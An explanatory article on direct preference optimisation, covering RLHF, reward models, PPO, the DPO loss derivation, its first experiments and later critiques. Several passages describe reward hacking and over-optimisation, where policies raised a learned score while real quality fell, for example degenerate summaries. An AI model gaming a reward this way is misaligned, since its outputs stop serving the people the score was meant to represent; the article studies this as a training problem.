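# Direct preference optimisation for language, speech and other generative models

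## Learning from human preferences before 2023

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes generative models, such as language models and speech synthesisers, using pairs of outputs in which a person or an automatic judge has picked the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The standard approach at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trained a separate network to score outputs, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce outputs that scored higher. DPO skips both steps and trains the model directly on the pairs, with a loss much like that of a classifier. Researchers have since applied it to image generation, speech synthesis and the cleaning of noisy recordings. In speech, a human recording of the desired output often exists, and experiments have given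 conflicting results on whether to use it as the preferred output in a pair.

DPO takes its objective, its model of human judgement and most of its vocabulary from RLHF, which researchers developed largely at OpenAI between 2017 and 2022.

### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

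$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the two-token output has a probability of 0.1. The product of hundreds of probabilities is extremely small, so training code adds their logarithms instead.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a language model as a policy, where each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. "Policy" here means the generative model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given an input.

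The simplest way to adapt a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good outputs for a set of inputs, and training raises the log-probability of each output's tokens, but not the prompt's. This needs only standard language-model training, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists three weaknesses. The SFT loss can penalise an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym equally. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the model trains on human text but must continue its own text when in use, where small errors can lead it into contexts unlike those it was trained on.

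### From comparisons to a reward model

In other tasks, people can recognise a good result but cannot easily produce one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied such tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a ready formula. The group asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and also found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale.

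*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. The pipeline starts from an SFT model, in this case one trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The model generates several answers to each new prompt, and a labeller ranks them by preference. Two answers are enough in principle, but OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs and the labeller only has to read the prompt once.

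Each pair consists of a preferred sample $y_w$ and a dispreferred sample $y_l$ (other names are chosen and rejected, or winner and loser). To turn such pairs into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

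$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that labellers will choose A in 73% of comparisons. With a gap of 3, the prediction is 95%. If the rewards were 102 and 101, the prediction would still be 73%, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

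The reward model is a network that learns these hidden scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Minimising the loss therefore widens the gaps that match the labels and narrows or reverses those that do not.

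Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters' mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward between two options grows, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. Raters also often disagree with one another, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. These figures suggest that a reward model is a reasonable substitute for one more labeller, but that it reproduces noisy judgements.

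### Maximising reward under a KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, the last stage trains the policy to produce answers that score well, while charging it for moving away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. For example, if an answer has become 20 times as probable as it was under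 the reference policy, the log-ratio is about 3, and the deduction from its reward is 0.15 at β = 0.05 and 1.5 at β = 0.5.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective, because generating text involves sampling discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. The objective has a closed-form solution, which DPO later built on, but it is impractical to compute directly. RLHF therefore used reinforcement learning, mostly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

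PPO runs in rounds. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A further network, the value model, estimates from the partial text at each token how much reward is still to come. Comparing that estimate with what actually followed gives the advantage $A_t$, which is positive when the token led to a better result than expected. The policy then takes several gradient steps on the same batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the rest. To keep these steps small, PPO clips the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch:

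$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12 in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though the second average was negative only because of one task.

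Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its version at the start of each round, so the policy can still change a lot over many rounds. The KL penalty limits the total change over training by penalising divergence from the fixed model that training started from. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the penalty is applied at each token, while the reward model's score is usually added only at the end of the answer.

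### What the penalty protects against

The reward model is trained on only a narrow range of answers, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of this by training summarisers with progressively weaker penalties and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimised policy summarised a post about taking up gymnastics with text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and many of its other summaries ended with "pls halp".

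The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, since their labellers judged only style.

It is less clear how much the KL penalty achieves beyond slowing the policy down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and found that the true score at a given KL distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, although this result may depend on the training settings. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, and that raising the penalty coefficient β reduced the reward without fully restoring the lost performance. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked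 better.

The penalty also does not correct labels that reward the wrong thing. The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its output to the human-written summaries by wide margins. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

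### Why the pipeline was costly and unstable

Training with human feedback was worth the effort because it let small models outperform much larger ones. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In summarisation, labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

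The first problem with PPO was memory, because it has to hold four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. It trains the policy and the value model at the same time. In the summarisation experiments, the policy, reward model and value model were all the same size. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) singles out the value model as an extra burden that later methods such as GRPO remove.

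Sampling adds to the computation PPO needs. PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning outputs of the model in training, so the policy has to generate new answers token by token, whereas SFT processes a finished text in one pass. Ziegler and colleagues used two million such answers per run. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement-learning run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation and SFT used 4.9. Pretraining GPT-3 took far more, at 3,640, so for a large laboratory the engineering was probably a heavier burden than the computation.

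Results depended on the settings, and runs with the same settings could differ. Ziegler and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could leave the policy at quite a different distance from the reference, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold that distance steady. They used a β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a default β of 0.05, with 0.0325 for larger reward models. OpenAI found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so it used one with 6 billion throughout, even for its largest policy, which had many more parameters.

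### Speech as tokens, and how to score it

Stiennon and colleagues named speech synthesis among the tasks to which their method could extend, since people can compare two clips as readily as two summaries. For a language model to generate speech, the sound must be represented as a sequence of tokens. Raw audio at 24,000 samples a second would make a ten-second clip 240,000 steps long. A neural audio codec shortens this sequence. Its encoder network turns each short frame of sound, typically some tens of milliseconds, into a vector. A quantiser then replaces the vector with the number of the nearest entry in a learned table, the codebook. This number is a speech token, and a decoder network turns the tokens back into sound. At 50 tokens a second, the ten-second clip is 500 tokens long.

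Many codecs use several codebooks per frame, each encoding the detail the previous one missed, which improves the sound but multiplies the number of tokens. Other systems derive their tokens from networks trained to recognise speech. These tokens carry more information about the words than about the voice, and a second model fills in the voice. The formula for $\pi(y \mid x)$ applies to both kinds of token, where $x$ is the text to speak, often with a short sample of the target voice, and $y$ is the sequence of speech tokens.

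Listening tests are slow, so speech researchers rely heavily on automatic measures. Word error rate (WER) measures how closely the spoken words match the intended text. A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and the rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended text. One missing word in a sentence of six gives a WER of about 17%. Character error rate (CER) does the same with characters and suits languages such as Chinese, which do not put spaces between words. Lower is better for both, but the recogniser's mistakes can raise both rates even when the speech is correct, and a strong recogniser may guess a slurred word correctly from context.

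Speaker similarity measures how closely the voice in a generated clip matches the target speaker's. A network trained to tell speakers apart turns the clip and a recording of the target speaker into vectors, called embeddings. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, with a maximum of 1. A clip can score well even if the words are garbled or the tone is flat.

Predicted quality scores estimate the rating that listeners would give, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The networks that produce them are trained on human ratings. UTMOS learned mainly from ratings of synthetic speech, NISQA from ratings of speech sent over telephone and internet connections, and DNSMOS from ratings of recordings after noise removal. A score is therefore most reliable for clips that resemble its network's training data, and reward models have the same limitation. Training a policy to raise such a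 score risks reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure does not, as happened with the over-optimised summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

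## The DPO loss and its first tests, May 2023

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution, but computing it for a language model would mean summing over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by rearranging the formula for the best policy to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model. The sum cancels, which leaves a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

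### Deriving the loss

The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over outputs that the policy generates, so for a given input $x$ they fit inside a single average. Dividing that average by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation without changing which policy is best:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right]$$

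Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is never negative, but its values over all outputs do not generally add up to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, makes it one:

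$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\pi^*$ in the denominator, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy being trained, so only the KL divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

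Suppose that an input has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and that β is 1.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio of optimal to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z$ = 2.793, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. Output B loses a little probability despite its positive reward, because its multiplier of 2.718 is slightly below the average of 2.793. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL penalty of 0.323, for a net score of 1.027. Staying at the reference policy would score 0.7. Always producing C would give the highest reward, 2, but the penalty of 1.609 would reduce the score to 0.391. A smaller β gives C more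 probability in the optimal policy, with 0.80 at β = 0.5 compared with 0.26 at β = 5.

With three outputs the sum is trivial. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real prompt. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

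In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.027, and adding it to the log-ratios in the last column gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Without it, every log-ratio is 1.027 below the true reward, but the gaps between them are still correct: 1 between A and B, and 1 between B and C. The Bradley-Terry model uses only these gaps. The two outputs in a pair answer the same input, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

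$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(q^*_w - q^*_l)\big), \qquad q^*_i = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $q^*_w$ and $q^*_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred samples. The formula gives the probability of a labeller's choice in terms of the optimal policy, with no reward function left in it. The optimal policy is unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and fitted it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of those choices:

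$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(q_w - q_l)\big)\Big], \qquad q_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the loss RLHF uses to train a reward model, with the reward network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

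The loss for one pair depends on four numbers: the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred samples under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred sample a log-probability of −60 and the dispreferred one −55. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the policy later gives both samples a log-probability of −58, the log-ratios are +2 and −3. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the loss is 0.474. Because the loss depends on changes from the reference policy, it has fallen even though the policy still does not favour the preferred sample. For this reason, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy.

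The original code for the loss is about a dozen lines long. Training needs no sampling or value model, and it uses two networks instead of PPO's four. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities in advance and then remove it from memory. The method also extends to rankings of more than two outputs, such as those from InstructGPT's labellers. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining output, and the partition function cancels in each choice.

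### What the implicit reward can represent

Rafailov and colleagues proved that defining the reward as a log-ratio of two policies still allows a reward function from every equivalence class. Two reward functions are in the same class if they differ only by an amount that depends on the input and not on the output. All the functions in a class give the same reward gaps between outputs for the same input, so they predict the same choices. They also lead to the same optimal policy, so it does not matter that preference data cannot distinguish between them.

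The theorem states that, if the reference policy gives every output some probability, each class contains exactly one reward function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. In the example, that function assigns −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 to the three outputs. It is the member of the class whose partition function equals 1, so its optimal policy needs no rescaling. DPO can therefore express any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, and a policy that has learned the pattern is already optimal for it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people often overlook that DPO learns a reward model. The policy's own probabilities encode that model, as the original paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", indicates.

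The theorem concerns what a policy could represent, but training may not find that policy. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on the same summary comparisons, in the same order and with the same settings. DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the reward models did at all three model sizes, and this result held across four random seeds. They suspected several causes, including that a reward model can change its score greatly through its final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to produce the same change.

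The derivation treats a whole output as one choice, but the output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum with one term per token. *From r to Q* (2024) rederived DPO at the token level and showed that these terms can serve as rewards for individual tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the partition function to explain part of PPO's instability. For some inputs nearly every likely answer earns a high reward, which makes $\beta \log Z(x)$ large, and for others nearly every answer earns a low one. This difference does not affect which policy is best, but unless it is subtracted, the training signal varies widely between inputs and the gradients become noisy. PPO can estimate the amount to subtract with its value model, but that model can be hard to train. Some earlier systems subtracted the reward of a human-written answer instead. DPO needs no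 such estimate because the term cancels within each pair of answers.

### The gradient and its weight

The loss for a pair depends only on the gap between its implicit rewards, $u = \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the frozen reference policy contributes nothing to the gradient of $u$. The gradient of the loss is therefore

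$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The appendix of the original paper prints the weight with the two rewards swapped, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives it in the order shown here.

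Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred sample up and that of the dispreferred sample down, with a weight set by the sigmoid in front. The weight is 0.5 when the implicit rewards are equal, as they are at the start. It rises to 0.95 if the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a gap of 3, and falls to 0.05 if it ranks the pair correctly by the same gap. The gradient therefore comes mainly from pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. A gap of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30 at β = 0.1 but only by 6 at β = 0.5, so the push on a pair fades more slowly when β is small.

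The weight also determines where training stops. In the three-output example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers comparing B and C will choose C 73% of the time. Once C's implicit reward exceeds B's by the correct amount, 1, each comparison that C won has a weight of 0.27, and each that B won has a weight of 0.73. The pushes towards C are more frequent but weaker, so they exactly balance the pushes towards B. Without the weight, the more frequent pushes towards C would always outweigh the others, and training would keep lowering the probability of B without limit. This balance depends on labellers comparing the same outputs repeatedly and sometimes disagreeing. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward widens, although the push becomes steadily weaker.

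Rafailov and colleagues tested an unweighted version of DPO, which they called unlikelihood. It raised the log-probability of the preferred sample and lowered that of the dispreferred one, with an optional coefficient on the second part. They included it in their comparison on a simple sentiment task but left it out of those on summarisation and dialogue, where its responses were generally meaningless. One summary consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated more than a hundred times. The reference policy enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes any link to the reference. The failure shows that pushing two probabilities apart needs some limit, but it doesn't show that DPO's limit is the best one.

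Other methods of the same period limited the push differently. Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback (SLiC-HF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the first modern method of this kind, came out before DPO but did not catch on. Liu and colleagues give its loss as

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

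The ranking part is zero once the preferred sample's log-probability exceeds the rejected sample's by the margin δ. The supervised part trains on a good output $y^*$, which helps keep the text coherent. SLiC-HF has no reference policy in its loss, so its margin applies to the probabilities themselves rather than to how much they have changed. RRHF scores several answers by their average log-probability per token and also adds a supervised term, but it still uses a reward model to rank them.

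### Testing the trade-off between reward and KL

The first experiment tested how well DPO optimises the objective it is derived from. This requires knowing the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues chose a task where an existing sentiment classifier could serve as that reward. A GPT-2-large model, already fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, was given the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Comparing the classifier's scores within each set of four gave six preference pairs, or 150,000 in total.

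A method can usually gain more reward by moving the policy further from the reference policy, so comparing rewards alone would favour the method that moved it furthest. The group therefore ran each method with several settings for how closely the policy should stay to the reference, for 22 runs in all. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. A method's frontier is the best reward it achieved at each KL divergence.

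DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL distance, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores and so could not be affected by errors in a learned reward model. DPO was given only which continuation in each pair had scored higher. The two methods have the same objective, so the difference must come from how well each one optimises it. The group also tuned one of its PPO versions, normalising the rewards and using batches of 1,024 samples.

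The task was easy in other ways. The texts were short, and the labels contained no human disagreement because the text with the higher classifier score was always preferred. DPO beat PPO, but in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), a different reinforcement-learning method matched DPO's reward on a summarisation task, where DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 25% higher.

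### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

Rafailov and colleagues ran a harder test, with human labels, on the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. They applied DPO and PPO to the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The summaries in the preference pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, so DPO learned from off-policy data. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones.

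The group repeated the test at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written summaries. PPO's best result, also at temperature 0, was 57%. At high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much more stable. DPO's best result also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which generates N summaries and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Supervised training on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, so the gain also depended on learning from the dispreferred summaries.

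The group barely tuned β for this task, setting it to 0.5 instead of their default of 0.1. Their other defaults included a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6.

Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical subjects, then compared summaries directly. They preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgements. The standard error is about three percentage points, and somewhat more because most pairs were judged by two volunteers each, so DPO's lead is probably real but small.

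The volunteers also compared the starting model with its PPO-trained version, and chose the starting model 43% of the time. PPO had thus improved the model only modestly, so it was a fairly weak baseline for DPO.

The study also compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. On the pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, and two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54% of comparisons with this prompt, but in only 47% with a simpler one that did not mention conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that with the simpler prompt GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the conciseness prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices were closer to the volunteers' with it. The human judgements are stronger evidence than GPT-4's,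 because changing the prompt could shift GPT-4's results by more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO.

The group tested the two Reddit-trained models on unfamiliar text by having them summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 again compared their summaries with human-written ones.

| Sampling temperature | DPO wins | PPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

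DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use. Neither model's summaries came close to the human-written ones. The test covered a single transfer between two summarisation tasks, and Rafailov and colleagues described the result as only initial evidence.

### Dialogue without a working PPO baseline

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a dispreferred reply. No suitable SFT model existed for these data, so the group fine-tuned the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO. The group then used GPT-4 to compare the DPO-trained model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset's test portion.

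DPO was the only computationally practical method that improved on the dataset's preferred replies. It performed about as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling, which requires generating 128 replies to every question. DPO reached its best performance fairly early in training. Its win rate later declined slightly, and the group suggested this might be over-optimisation of the kind already known from RLHF.

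This experiment did not properly compare DPO with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the original Pythia-2.8B. Instead, they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, because of their summarisation results and because both methods optimise the same learned reward.

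Individual examples also show how noisy the comparison was. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the preferred reply in the dataset was "11". The DPO model answered nine but rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's reply and wrongly called it correct.

### Later doubts about the PPO baseline

Later work on the same datasets suggests that the original PPO results were weak. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation pipeline in detail, and their best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. The judge was GPT-3.5, so the figure is not directly comparable with the original 57%. On the dialogue data, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) improved PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO then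 won 42% of comparisons with DPO, lost 30% and tied the rest.

PPO may not have been the strongest reinforcement-learning method to test against, since a simpler one beat it by 10.3 percentage points on summarisation in *Back to Basics* (2024). But DPO still won 59% of summary comparisons against PPO in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), so its lead did not depend only on one laboratory's settings. The original experiments are therefore good evidence that DPO could match the PPO training most researchers could manage in 2023, but much weaker evidence that it was the better method.

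The DPO paper also left open whether the method would work on models with more than 6 billion parameters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adoption took some months while users worked out which data to use and found that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Wider adoption began with Zephyr-β, released in October 2023. Later models trained with DPO or one of its variants include Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion parameters.

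## What the loss assumes about the reference policy, from late 2023

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only under conditions that the derivation assumes. The reference policy must give some probability to every output that matters, and the training pairs must come from it or from a similar model. Labellers' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model and include some disagreement. The trained policy must also be flexible enough to represent the best solution. From late 2023, researchers worked out what happens when these conditions fail, and several proposed losses that use the reference policy differently or not at all.

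### Outputs that the reference policy rarely produces

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Exact zeros are rare because language models give every token some probability, but very small probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and all its other answers have a reward of 0. The optimal policy will produce the excellent answer half the time only if its reward is 13.8β, which is 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 0.5. Pairs sampled from the reference policy would almost never include this answer, so the labels would provide little or no information about its reward.

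### Pairs from an unknown model

As Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO, the reference policy generates both outputs in each pair, and people choose between them. In practice, developers prefer to reuse public datasets. If the SFT model that generated the data is available, it becomes the reference policy. If not, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred samples and use it as the reference, as in their dialogue experiment with Pythia-2.8B.

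Fitting the reference policy to the preferred half of the data brings it closer to the unknown model that produced the data. Without this step, training may adjust the probabilities of texts that the policy would rarely generate, and the effect on its usual outputs then depends on how the network generalises. The step is only a partial remedy because the unknown model also produced the other half of the data. The reference policy also differs from the source of the data in speech systems that use human recordings as preferred samples.

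### When one output always wins

If labellers choose one output over another with probability $p$, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals $\log(p/(1-p))$. The gap is 1 when labellers agree 73% of the time, 4.6 when they agree 99% of the time, and infinite when they always agree. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that in this last case the policy can reach the optimum only by giving the losing output a probability of zero. Changing β cannot prevent this, because the required gap in log-ratios is the reward gap divided by β, which is still infinite.

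Unanimous labels are common even when people's preferences are mixed. If 80% of people prefer an output, it wins all three of three comparisons about half the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference recorded in them looks certain.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the ideal reward would also be infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits such data and gives finite scores, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Stopping training early helps, but then the length of training restrains the policy instead of β.

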